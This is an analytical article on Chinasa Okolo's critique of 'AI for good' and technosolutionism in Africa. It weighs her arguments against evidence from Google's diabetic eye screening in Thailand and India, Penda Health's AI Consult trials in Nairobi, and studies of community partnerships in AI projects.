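# Chinasa T. Okolo's critique of "AI for good" and technosolutionism in Africa

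## Okolo's case against AI as a cure for Africa's problems

Chinasa T. Okolo is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects Africa and other poorer regions, and how governments there might regulate it. She grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, the daughter of Nigerian immigrants. For her doctorate at Cornell University she did ethnographic research, closely observing frontline health workers in rural India in their own surroundings to learn how they understood and valued AI. She then became a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and founded Technecultura, the base for her research and advocacy. She now also works on AI policy at the United Nations. She criticises African AI policy partly as someone who has worked on it, having helped draft Nigeria's national AI strategy and advised on the African Union's continental one.

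Much of her criticism concerns projects called "AI for social good" or "AI for good". These apply AI in areas such as health, farming or aid, and their backers often tie them to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that all UN member states adopted in 2015. Technosolutionism is the belief that technology, especially digital technology and automation, can solve social problems. An "AI for good" project need not be technosolutionist. For example, an engineer may build a tool that spots diseased cassava plants without believing that it will end hunger. Okolo usually studies the Global South, which she also calls the "Global Majority" and defines as Africa, South and Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

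### The Kigali summit and the 2025 essay

Okolo made the case most directly in an essay for Brookings on 1 August 2025, four months after she attended the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda. Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) hosted the summit with the World Economic Forum on 3 and 4 April. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025) counts more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. The programme included Bill Gates, OpenAI head Sam Altman, and Okolo, who was on a panel about young innovators.

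Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, called the event a milestone because many observers considered it the first major international forum to represent African views on AI comprehensively. It also produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 of the African Union's 55 member states signed. But she questioned whether the signatories would carry it out, because those of earlier declarations, such as Britain's Bletchley Declaration, had disclosed little about how they would implement them.

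The summit's tone troubled her. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, someone handed out a report with the claim that "AI is the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa." Okolo saw this as pure technosolutionism. Her essay doesn't name the report's author or quote anything else from it, and the capital letters suggest a heading, so readers can't tell what argument or qualifications accompanied the claim. The claim is thin evidence for the mood of a two-day event, but it is a clear example of the belief she describes.

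The claim is also hard to believe given figures in Okolo's earlier work. *AI in the Global South* (Okolo, 2023) cited World Bank data in which 30.4 percent of people in rural Sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, compared with 98.3 percent in rural South Asia and 96.5 percent in rural Latin America and the Caribbean. The latter two regions did not need modern AI to transform electricity, which is surely a critical sector.

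Okolo then turned from the handout to the people behind such claims. Technology companies want to sell applications to consumers, businesses and governments, and she thought African governments were probably the largest potential market for AI on the continent. A seller therefore has a conflict of interest when it judges whether its product is needed. The session's sponsors fit this description. Sand Technologies builds AI applications for companies and governments, according to Mastercard Foundation's *Global AI Summit on Africa*. Its founder, Fred Swaniker, had earlier founded the African Leadership Group, to which the university belongs. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* reports that the company's philanthropic arm had also given the university's foundation a grant to study how AI could address poverty, hunger and disease, but it does not connect the grant to the Kigali report.

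Because Okolo's argument concerns interests, her own funding is relevant too. Brookings disclosed beneath the essay that Google is one of its general, unrestricted donors, and stated that donations do not influence its authors' findings. Okolo also lists Google among the past supporters of her research. The funding does not seem to have made her very deferential here, since she was criticising a session that Google paid for. But the case shows that Google's money supports a good part of the critics' side of the debate as well as the seller's.

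Okolo also criticised talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined as a hypothetical AI able to understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks at or above human level. Someone at the summit had said that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025. She answered that neither current progress nor expert consensus supported that date, and argued that a system that fails in most of the world's languages and settings can hardly be called general. She was equally sceptical of a plan to build a large language model for every African language, and thought smaller models were more promising.

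Okolo therefore warns that hype should not draw governments away from development work they need to do whether or not they adopt AI. She was blunter at a roundtable in February 2026 (transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, 2026), where she named the belief that AI is a panacea as the chief misconception about it. Building hospitals, paying teachers and installing reliable grids, she said, would solve the problems "easier and better", which she then corrected to "maybe not easier but better". Those projects would also leave less room for officials to divert money or waste it on systems that do not work. The 2025 essay gives no example of a government that neglected a clinic or a power line for AI. In 2026 she came closer to providing evidence, reporting from her work with the World Bank that suppliers were "bombarding" African governments with products, many of them in her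 view unnecessary, and that many governments lacked the staff to assess them.

### The optimists' numbers

C4IR Rwanda's account of the summit shows what Okolo was reacting to. It states that by 2030 AI stands to add $19.9 trillion to the world economy and $2.9 trillion to Africa's, which could lift 11 million Africans out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. It does not show how these figures were calculated. They are promotional: Yorktown Solutions, a firm that files with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent, distributed the same text in Washington on behalf of the Rwanda Development Board.

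They are also far out of line with other forecasts. In 2023 Okolo quoted an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI might add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $1.7 trillion of that going to the entire Global South outside China. The summit's organisers promised $2.9 trillion for Africa alone. Google's *Africa's AI Moment* puts the gain for Sub-Saharan Africa at $30 billion by 2030. That figure leaves out North Africa, but this cannot explain a gap of almost a hundredfold. Perhaps one forecaster counted a single year's output and another a running total. CIPESA, an African technology policy group, reported that speakers at a webinar on the eve of the summit criticised the $2.9 trillion prediction. Google's estimate is a little awkward for Okolo's argument from incentives, because the company has products to sell but published by far the smaller number, though it still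 called the gain "staggering".

According to Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026), AI would add 0.2 percent to the region's GDP over a decade at present levels of preparedness, which the article calls "little more than a rounding error". The gain could reach about 4 percent if countries laid the right foundations for adoption and the benefits spread beyond firms that are already online. On these figures, nearly all of the benefit depends on work that must be done before or alongside the introduction of AI. This is hard to reconcile with African Business' opinion piece *Africa’s AI moment* (2025), which promised in the week of the summit that AI offered development without dependence on aid, imported technology or "legacy infrastructure".

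Other optimists make more modest, or at least more specific, claims. In *Africa's AI Opportunity*, written for Google ahead of an African Union summit, Murito (2026) pointed to better weather predictions and to Google's support for Jacaranda Health, which works to improve maternal care. Some of the enthusiasm comes from within Africa. Yemi Keri, who heads the African Business Angel Network, makes the case for AI as a "development equaliser" in The Club of Rome's *Africa's AI crossroads with Yemi Keri*, imagining a teacher who can reach 400 students instead of 20. In the same conversation, she presses for African control of data. A chapter in Brookings' *Foresight Africa 2025-2030* (2025) argues that AI could double African countries' GDP growth rate by 2035.

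In her 2023 article, Okolo wrote that AI could advance farming, health and schooling, but warned against treating it as a panacea. She listed projects to diagnose cassava disease in East Africa, interpret fetal ultrasounds in Zambia and keep expectant mothers in rural India enrolled in a telehealth programme. She described the projects' aims but cited no measured results for them.

### Could the AI boom pay for the basics?

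Okolo's strongest concession in the 2025 essay is that pursuing AI could improve a country's infrastructure. A country needs steady electricity, telecommunications, cloud computing and educated people to take a serious part in AI research. If governments and investors pay for these in order to have AI, she reasoned, citizens may end up with more reliable power, wider internet access and better schools, which might in turn lead to better health care and higher farm yields. The power lines and schools would remain even if what she called the current AI bubble contracted.

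This argument for AI investment holds even for someone who expects little from AI. The need for infrastructure is large. According to Okolo's 2023 article, internet penetration in Africa was 36 percent in 2021, up from eight percent ten years before. The article also cites a World Bank estimate that connecting 100 million Africans in remote areas would cost at least $100 billion. NTU (2026) reported that 77 percent of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa suffer power outages.

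Whether the spillover happens depends on what gets built and where. A village clinic gains a good deal from a new transmission line that serves both it and a data centre, but nothing from a data centre on the edge of a capital city that runs on its own generators. Okolo wrote only that the benefits "could" follow, and she gave no case in which they had. Paying for rural electricity directly is a more dependable way to get it. The spillover argument is strongest where AI attracts money that would not otherwise have come.

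Philip Tigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, gave a different reply at the February 2026 roundtable. He agreed that electricity, connectivity and literacy were "unfinished business", but wanted to use AI to finish it. He said Kenya had learned from AI analysis that its approach to last-mile electricity connections was partly wrong. If that is right, a government need not always choose between AI and the grid, because a little spending on AI can improve a large investment in the grid. He also advised governments not to buy AI for chat, which is close to Okolo's view.

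### Mutiso and Birhane

On the day the Kigali summit opened, the journal *Science* published *Beyond the Binary*, an editorial by the energy researcher Rose M. Mutiso criticizing the polarized debate over AI. Mutiso (2025) cited headlines about ending poverty forever with AI alongside others that called AI bad news for the Global South. She argued that such thinking leads to paralysis, because people who see only a miracle or a menace cannot make sound decisions under uncertainty (passage reproduced in Energy for Growth Hub, *Beyond the binary*, 2025).

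Mutiso wrote four months before Okolo's essay appeared, so she was not responding to it, and her criticism does not apply to most of it. Okolo acknowledges that AI has benefits, recommends kinds of AI that suit weak infrastructure, and asks for evidence. Her title, with its talk of a saviour, is more binary than the text. The two women largely agree on priorities. Mutiso's earlier editorial, *AI in Africa: Basics Over Buzz* (2024), opened with a South African deputy minister visiting Lengau, the continent's fastest supercomputer, to find out how rolling blackouts were affecting it. Mutiso's advice had little effect on the wider argument, to judge by Africa Is a Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), which still describes a contest between hopes of leapfrogging and warnings of extraction.

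Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, goes much further than Okolo. In *AI for Good*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Birhane (2026) argued that ending hunger or gender violence takes political will, negotiation and the restructuring of existing systems, which no technology, including AI, can supply. She added that AI systems learn from data that encode inequality, and that the "AI for good" label helps companies deflect criticism. She would drop the term and support small community projects that make no grand claims. Okolo, by contrast, helps write AI strategies and wants to improve them.

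Birhane's first point holds for whole problems but less well for their parts. AI will not redistribute land, but a better rain forecast may still save a harvest, and forecasting is not hard for political reasons. Her prediction that "AI for good" will further harm marginalized people rests, as she acknowledged, on expectation and intuition. Her demand that governments ask for sound empirical evidence of benefit before adopting these systems is more useful, and it specifies who should act on Okolo's general call for "evidence-based approaches".

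### The essay against the AI of late 2026

In August 2025, Okolo wrote that "AI systems are quite far from being generally intelligent." That no longer describes the leading models by the first half of Okolo's definition, the ability to learn and apply knowledge across many tasks. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The speaker who expected AGI by the end of 2025 looks early, but less foolish than Okolo suggested.

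Her objection in principle holds up better. A system that writes software well may still be unable to advise a farmer in Hausa. At the February 2026 roundtable, Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town said models still lacked enough local context and language. Okolo had changed her emphasis somewhat by then, and told the same audience that these systems "have changed the world already".

The argument from incentives applies however capable AI is. A company that sells a very capable product has as much reason to exaggerate the need for it as one that sells a poor product, and probably has more customers who will believe it. This incentive gives a government reason to check the claim that the product is needed, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

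Okolo's argument about priorities is stronger for electricity and connectivity than for teachers and hospitals. The case for electricity and connectivity grows stronger as AI improves, because people without access miss out on more. But AI might do part of the work of a teacher or nurse whom a district cannot hire, using a strong model on a cheap phone. The Point's *Unlocking the potential* raises the possibility that AI could bypass existing bottlenecks as mobile phones once did. Okolo could treat that prospect as hype in 2025, but a ministry choosing today between a tutoring system and more teachers would need trial results for both, and she has offered none.

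## When AI tools do not fit local conditions

A machine-learning model tends to do best on cases that resemble the examples it was trained on. Suppose a company trains one on sharp scans from good hospitals, then installs it in a clinic with a dim examination room and a slow internet connection. The model may make more mistakes because the clinic's images are different. The staff also have to fit it into a routine that its designers may never have watched, so even if it works as intended, it may add to the nurses' work or send patients on unnecessary journeys.

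Okolo made this argument five years before her Kigali essay, in *AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a workshop paper from her doctoral years. She based it on a single case from Thailand.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60 percent of diabetics every year, but the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take ten weeks. Google's model detected the disease with more than 90 percent accuracy and could, in principle, return a result in ten minutes.

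Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that tried the system. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject lower-quality images to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections added to the delay, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic screened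 only ten of them in the first two hours.

Okolo also stresses the harm of false positives. A patient whom the system wrongly flags suffers the worry of a diagnosis and loses more working days to appointments far from home. In Thailand, some of this burden also fell on patients who had received no diagnosis from the system, because the study's rules at first sent everyone with an unreadable image to an ophthalmologist. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules so that eye specialists first looked at the image alongside the patient's records. This change spared some patients the trip and did not require retraining the model.

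Okolo concluded that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if Google had done its human-centred research before deployment. This is somewhat hard on Google. She writes in her own paper that the researchers did fieldwork before and after they installed the system, and the installation was a supervised study with consenting patients, meant to expose such problems before wider use. However, Engadget quotes the researchers as saying they had begun design workshops with nurses "since this research". By then the system already had the European safety mark that allowed its use in Thailand. Regulators had asked how accurate it was but had not required Google to show that it helped patients.

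### The same system in later trials

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4 percent of cases that threatened sight, against 84.8 percent for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and it cleared healthy patients about as reliably as they did. The researchers enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and Beede's paper came out in April 2020. The accuracy results and the nurses' complaints therefore date from roughly the same period, not from before and after a repair. Both can be true because accuracy does not measure how long patients wait.

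In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), the ophthalmologists Yuan and Lee made a related criticism. They called benefits such as better referral attendance and less work for human graders "implied but unproven", and pointed out that patients the system flags may still be unable to see a specialist.

The best evidence from routine use comes from India, where Google's system had screened some 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Google, had ophthalmologists regrade a random sample of 4,537 images. Among readable photographs, the system caught 97.0 percent of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4 percent of the rest. But it still rejected 20.9 percent of images as unreadable, about the same share as in the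 Thai clinics years earlier, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1 percent. For patients over 60, the system rejected nearly a third of images.

The researchers describe the high bar for image quality as a choice. Google set it so that the grades would be accurate, and a hospital could in principle lower it and accept more errors. If so, some of the misfit that Okolo describes is a trade-off that better fieldwork can inform but not remove. The system has spread despite the misfit, and Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

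### Health workers in rural India

Okolo's own fieldwork was with people who had less training than the Thai nurses. Community health workers bring basic care to villages, and developers increasingly want to give them diagnostic apps. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues studied how such workers in rural India saw these tools by showing them a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia. According to Vota's (2025) summary on the development website ICTworks, the workers knew very little about AI and often misunderstood how it worked. Many assumed that it worked like a human brain.

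In a village, a worker who thinks of the app as a sort of colleague may expect it to notice what a colleague would, such as a child who looks much sicker than the recorded symptoms suggest. According to ICTworks, the study's main advice to developers was to understand the setting thoroughly before deploying anything there. The workers were reacting to a video, though, so the study recorded their expectations of such a tool without testing how it would perform on their rounds.

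A second study, *If it is easy to understand then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), came a step closer to actual use by interviewing Indian health workers who had tried a design probe, a mock-up that researchers build to draw out reactions. The probe predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. The researchers asked which parts of an AI system a novice needs explained. A health worker who cannot explain why the app recommends taking a baby to hospital has little to tell the parents. The study also examined patients' trust in the tool and in the worker using it.

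### Fieldwork first

Okolo's main remedy is to study a place before installing anything there. In the 2020 paper she recommended ethnographic research, like hers in India, and feasibility studies to check whether the equipment, connections and staff can support the tool. She also urged researchers to publish their failures, because otherwise researchers hear mostly about successes or projects from large, well-funded institutions.

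She sorted the questions for developers under four headings. Ethics covers whether anyone needs the system, what justifies putting it in this place, and whose workload will grow. Culture covers the values that developers build in and how local people regard new technology. Feasibility covers whether the system works, because "your solution can't have impact if it doesn't work." Explainability covers whether users understand what the system is doing and why.

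The Thai study shows how this kind of research can reveal problems that no accuracy test would. Some nurses were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings of eye photographs, and they hoped to use the AI's results as proof. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues. Okolo does not say how bad the answers under the four headings must be before a team should drop a project, or who should have the power to make it do so.

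### Smaller models and African languages

In the 2025 essay, Okolo also named small language models, edge computing, federated learning and quantization as promising where power and connections are weak, but she did not explain how they work or cite results for them.

Quantization means storing a model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, with less precision. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 7 billion parameters fill 14 gigabytes, which is too much for most phones. At 4 bits each, they fill 3.5 gigabytes, though the model also needs some working memory. The parameters have to be rounded, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. This often makes the model only slightly worse, but a developer would have to check the loss on the actual task and in the actual language.

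A model that small is easier to run on a phone or clinic computer instead of in a distant data centre, an approach called edge computing. In Thailand this would have removed the wait for uploads, but it would not have fixed the dim rooms. According to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review, portable cameras and offline AI can extend eye screening to rural settings, although poor images and a shortage of specialists still limit it.

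In federated learning, each clinic trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which averages them and returns an improved model. Patient records stay in the clinic, and the model learns from the kind of photographs that clinics actually take. But someone still has to label those photographs, and a clinic sending a full update of the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would have to upload 14 gigabytes each round. Engineers can make the upload much smaller by training only a small part of the model.

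Okolo thought the plan to build a large language model for every African language was technically infeasible because the data and infrastructure are lacking. She is probably right about separate models, since Africans speak about 2,000 languages and a large model learns from more text than has ever been written in most of them. But developers usually train a single model on many languages at once, so that part of what it learns from a widely written language carries over to others. Okolo's objection does not rule out this approach, which seems more likely to give a farmer advice in Hausa.

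The quality of the advice would have to be measured separately in each language, and the essay gave no scores. In February 2026, Jonathan Shock said that models still lacked enough local language. This was an expert's judgement rather than a test result, but it suggests that the problem had persisted through several generations of models. Small models do not fully solve it either, because shrinking a model saves memory and electricity but does not produce more Hausa text.

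### An AI assistant in Nairobi

The strongest evidence against general pessimism about such tools comes from Rwanda, where researchers screened 827 people with diabetes and randomly assigned the 275 whom the AI flagged to hear the result at once or wait for a human grader. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, reports that 51.5 percent of those who heard at once went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of the others. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it is the kind of measured change in patients' behavior that Yuan and Lee had found missing in Thailand.

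A much larger study took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. Whenever an officer finishes a key part of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to the model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer may ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one. In every case, the officer makes the final decision.

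*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had divided the officers at random within each clinic. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the records and supplied several of the paper's authors.

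A second trial focused on patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 Penda patients and counted how many had a treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that did not clear up, within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but omitted that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

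In the trial, Kenyan family doctors judged that officers with the tool wrote down better diagnoses and treatment plans. The model cost four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The reviewers judged 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice with red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A health ministry therefore has good evidence that the tool improves clinicians' decisions, but does not know whether patients recover any better.

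### Did local adaptation make the difference?

Penda did much of what Okolo recommends. It put Kenyan treatment guidelines into the model's instructions, without retraining the model, and stopped it from asking for tests that the clinics could not do. In early trials, officers learned to ignore red alerts when they saw too many, so staff raised the alert threshold for incomplete patient histories. Staff then watched officers at every clinic and found that answers were arriving too late to be useful, a problem they had missed in earlier testing. Engineers rewrote the software until the average reply took less than three seconds.

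Even then, officers who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the underlying problems in the first month than those who could not. Penda responded by having respected colleagues coach the officers and by telling each officer how they compared with the rest. Korom and colleagues found that the effect grew after that.

This suggests, but does not show, that adaptation explains the result. The faster software, the coaching and users' familiarity with the tool all came within a few weeks of one another, and neither study compared AI Consult with an unadapted chatbot. A capable model was presumably necessary too. Penda's history offers some support for simpler tools. In 2019 and 2020 it used fixed decision trees, with no AI, to remind officers of the guidelines for common conditions. Together with other quality work, this raised adherence from 40 percent to more than 90 percent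 within a year. The reminders covered only a narrow range of conditions, so Penda went on to language models.

Okolo's technical advice gets less support. AI Consult depends on a large model in a distant data centre, an arrangement she wanted African developers to rely on less. It works for a private clinic chain in Nairobi that has kept electronic records since 2017. Agweyu and colleagues warn that rural and public clinics may differ, but they also think the benefit could be larger in places that start from a lower standard of care. Okolo's argument suggests it could be smaller, since those clinics are the most likely to lose their connection during a consultation.

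## How projects sideline communities, and the case for shared leadership

Penda had built its own AI assistant, so it could get the software rewritten when it found the tool was answering too slowly. Many charities and public agencies lack that option. They join "AI for good" projects as community organisations, meaning non-profits, government services and international bodies that work with the people a project is meant to help. A separate technology team, usually from a university or a company, builds the system, often with money from a third party.

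*Come to us first* (2024), which Okolo co-wrote with Hongjin Lin, Naveena Karusala, Catherine D'Ignazio and Krzysztof Gajos, studied these partnerships from the community organisations' side. It drew on interviews with 16 people who had worked for such organisations on 14 projects. Many of them had expected a working tool, but only two of the projects produced one that went into real-world use.

### How a project drifts

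Projects often began to drift away from communities at the grant stage. One interviewee, at an international organisation in the United States, had applied with colleagues for a technology company's grant, which offered three months of help from a student research team. They submitted several ideas, but the company passed over the one that mattered most to the organisation. The students built a language model for analysing policy documents and the project led to a publication, but nobody ever used the model because the funding ended. Another interviewee, who was building a platform for humanitarian data, complained of the "perverse incentive of responding to the donor", which can produce a platform that has everything the funder wants but that field staff won't use.

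Three of the same researchers, without Okolo, then studied what funders ask for. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about $410 million in total. Every funder had its headquarters in the Global North, the world's richer countries, though nine of the documents were aimed at Africa. Funders that expected community involvement seldom wanted more than consultation, and often only once a team was ready to install its system. In one call, UNICEF sought for-profit start-ups with a working prototype and did not mention consulting the people who would use it. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $5.5 million for satellite data and AI in Africa to two groups of researchers based in the United States. These documents show what funders wanted, which may differ from what the projects did, and the researchers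 don't claim that their sample is representative.

Academic teams are also under pressure to produce results that other researchers will find new. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 researchers, most of them academics in the Global North. One described adding "unnecessary methodological improvements" to papers so that reviewers would accept the fieldwork. One co-author of the study had added trivial theorems for the same reason. A doctoral student may spend months on the engineering needed to get a tool into use and publish nothing from it, while classmates publish three papers a year.

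Papers also tend to report accuracy, which may matter little to the community organisation. An interviewee in New Zealand, whose organisation worked on a model for Indigenous languages, wanted to know how many Indigenous people were using it. The university partner got its publications, but the community did not take up the model. The accuracy figure can also be wrong. A project manager in the Chilean government, who had more practical experience of machine learning than the students on the project, doubted their score of more than 90 percent. The manager suspected overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

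Projects can also fail because their funding ends too soon. The only interviewee based in Africa worked for a Kenyan non-profit that wanted software to judge the quality of grassland from satellite data. Training the model required about a thousand measurements of real grass. Technical support stopped when the funding ended after a year, and the software was never deployed. In *Funding AI for Good*, the median grant lasted a year and a half, and most funders made no provision for upkeep afterwards. In one call for climate projects, Canadian and Swedish development agencies told applicants to find money for upkeep themselves.

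A funder may never learn that a tool went unused. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Its authors know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants.

Community organisations can also cause projects to fail. Majumdar and colleagues heard of one that took months to realise it had never collected the data a project needed, and of a hospital contact who kept researchers waiting for a year and a half. Another team gave wildlife groups grants to hire maintenance staff, but the groups still could not keep the system running. The paper cites a study in which 72 percent of such projects never left research and development. Funders and publishing incentives explain some of that figure, but probably not all.

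### Two deployments out of fourteen

*Come to us first* describes two successes. One was a chatbot that answered farmers' questions, run by an organisation whose interviewee was in Colombia. The other was a platform that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. It used a "simple" linear regression, a decades-old method that predicts an outcome by adding up weighted factors. The interviewee preferred this to a "very high-end AI tool" that only highly trained analysts could run.

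In both cases the community organisation had a definite need, helped choose the problem and the solution, and made sure its staff could use the result. The Colombian interviewee's organisation insisted on training and kept the chatbot running after its university partner left. From this and the other interviews, the researchers concluded that co-leadership by community organisations is "essential" for more effective and lasting projects.

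The numbers are too small to support such a strong word. Community organisations had initiated seven of the 14 projects, and both deployments were among those seven. If who initiated a project made no difference, the chance of this would be 7/14 × 6/13, or about 0.23. The count of seven may also be too low, because the organisation with the three-month grant had applied for it, but the researchers did not class that interviewee as an initiator. With a count of eight, the chance rises to 8/14 × 7/13, or about 0.31. At least five projects that community organisations started, including the Kenyan one, never reached deployment.

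The successes have other possible explanations too. The organisation behind the election platform had hired a software company, and a paying customer can insist on getting what it asked for. Money may therefore explain both the organisation's control and the working product. A linear regression is also easier to keep running than most AI.

The researchers approached 50 organisations, of which 14 replied, and found further interviewees through referrals. They searched only in English and thought their sample probably favoured better-publicised projects, which may also have had better outcomes. If so, two in 14 overstates the usual success rate. But people whose projects had disappointed them may have been keener to talk. The study includes only one African case. Its interviews are much better evidence of how a community organisation loses control than of how often this happens or what would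 prevent it.

### What the developers said

People who build these tools gave Okolo a more positive account. For *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 practitioners working on projects in the Global South, seven of them from African countries. Eight had involved users or other stakeholders in choosing problems, and eight had deployed something. Several had experienced the problem they were trying to solve. A Ugandan practitioner, for example, took up occupational health after breathing in dust at work, rather than as an outsider looking for a use for a tool.

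This makes it hard to say that developers simply ignore communities, but it does not refute *Come to us first*. The developers were describing their own conduct, and all of them had experience engaging with users. Each could draw on several projects, whereas *Come to us first* counted projects one by one. "Some level of deployment" may mean a small pilot, and a developer who asks stakeholders what they need may still make the decision alone.

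Most of these practitioners seem to have meant well but lacked a method. They relied on what one called a "hodgepodge" of meetings, surveys and messages. Another said, "I kinda just try my best." Of the eight who had deployed a system, three had handed it over to users, while the others went on maintaining theirs. Continued maintenance might keep users dependent on the developer, but it also provides the support that the Kenyan non-profit lost.

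All 12 practitioners thought their work would benefit from explanation methods, which show, for example, which inputs led a model to its answer. Only three used any. The others cited a lack of expertise, time or computing power, and some practitioners doubted that users with little experience of AI would benefit. Explanations matter for shared leadership because people cannot easily dispute a decision they do not understand. Okolo and Lin recommend wider use of models simple enough to understand directly, which is another argument for the linear regression.

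### Sharing the lead

*Come to us first* states its main remedy in its title. Interviewees wanted technology teams to approach them before choosing a problem, share leadership throughout and train their staff. The authors group these demands under "data co-liberation", a principle from D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism* (2020), in which communities and technical experts lead data projects together. The authors also want community organisations to receive a share of the money and take part in decisions. They cite researchers who apply jointly with a community partner for grants from outside the usual academic sources, so that the project has no official leader and no duty to publish in academic venues.

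*Funding AI for Good* applies the idea to funders. It recommends that they make community members co-applicants who receive money directly, pay for time for partners to get to know one another before anyone defines the problem, and cover maintenance after launch. Its best African example is a mental health data prize from Wellcome, a British foundation. An earlier round, for Britain and South Africa, drew fewer South African applicants than expected. For the next round, Wellcome gave the African Population and Health Research Center a leading role in setting the themes and choosing the winners. The partners extended the timetable and planned to include someone with personal experience of mental health problems on the selection panel. Community engagement still counted for only 10 percent of an applicant's score.

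The same paper mentions SignSupport, an app that helps deaf people in Cape Town talk to pharmacists. Researchers developed it with the city's Deaf community, trained members to manage a computer lab and administer systems, and then stepped back. The paper doesn't present SignSupport as an AI system, but most of the projects in *Come to us first* lacked this kind of handover.

Okolo and Lin propose a more formal process, in which developers and users write a project "constitution" together. The developers would first explain the project, its goals and its intended users. The users would then say what they agreed and disagreed with, and discussion would continue until everyone reached a consensus on a final set of goals. The document would guide how the team built and evaluated the system and how it explained decisions to users. Okolo and Lin based the idea on an exercise in which the AI company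 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew on the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot's language model.

The proposal is untested, and it leaves out the funder. If a company has already picked the topic and will pay for only three months, a constitution agreed between students and farmers cannot change the topic or extend the funding. The constitution would work better if the funder made it a condition of the grant and allowed the students and farmers to reconsider which problem to work on.

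### African projects with more local control

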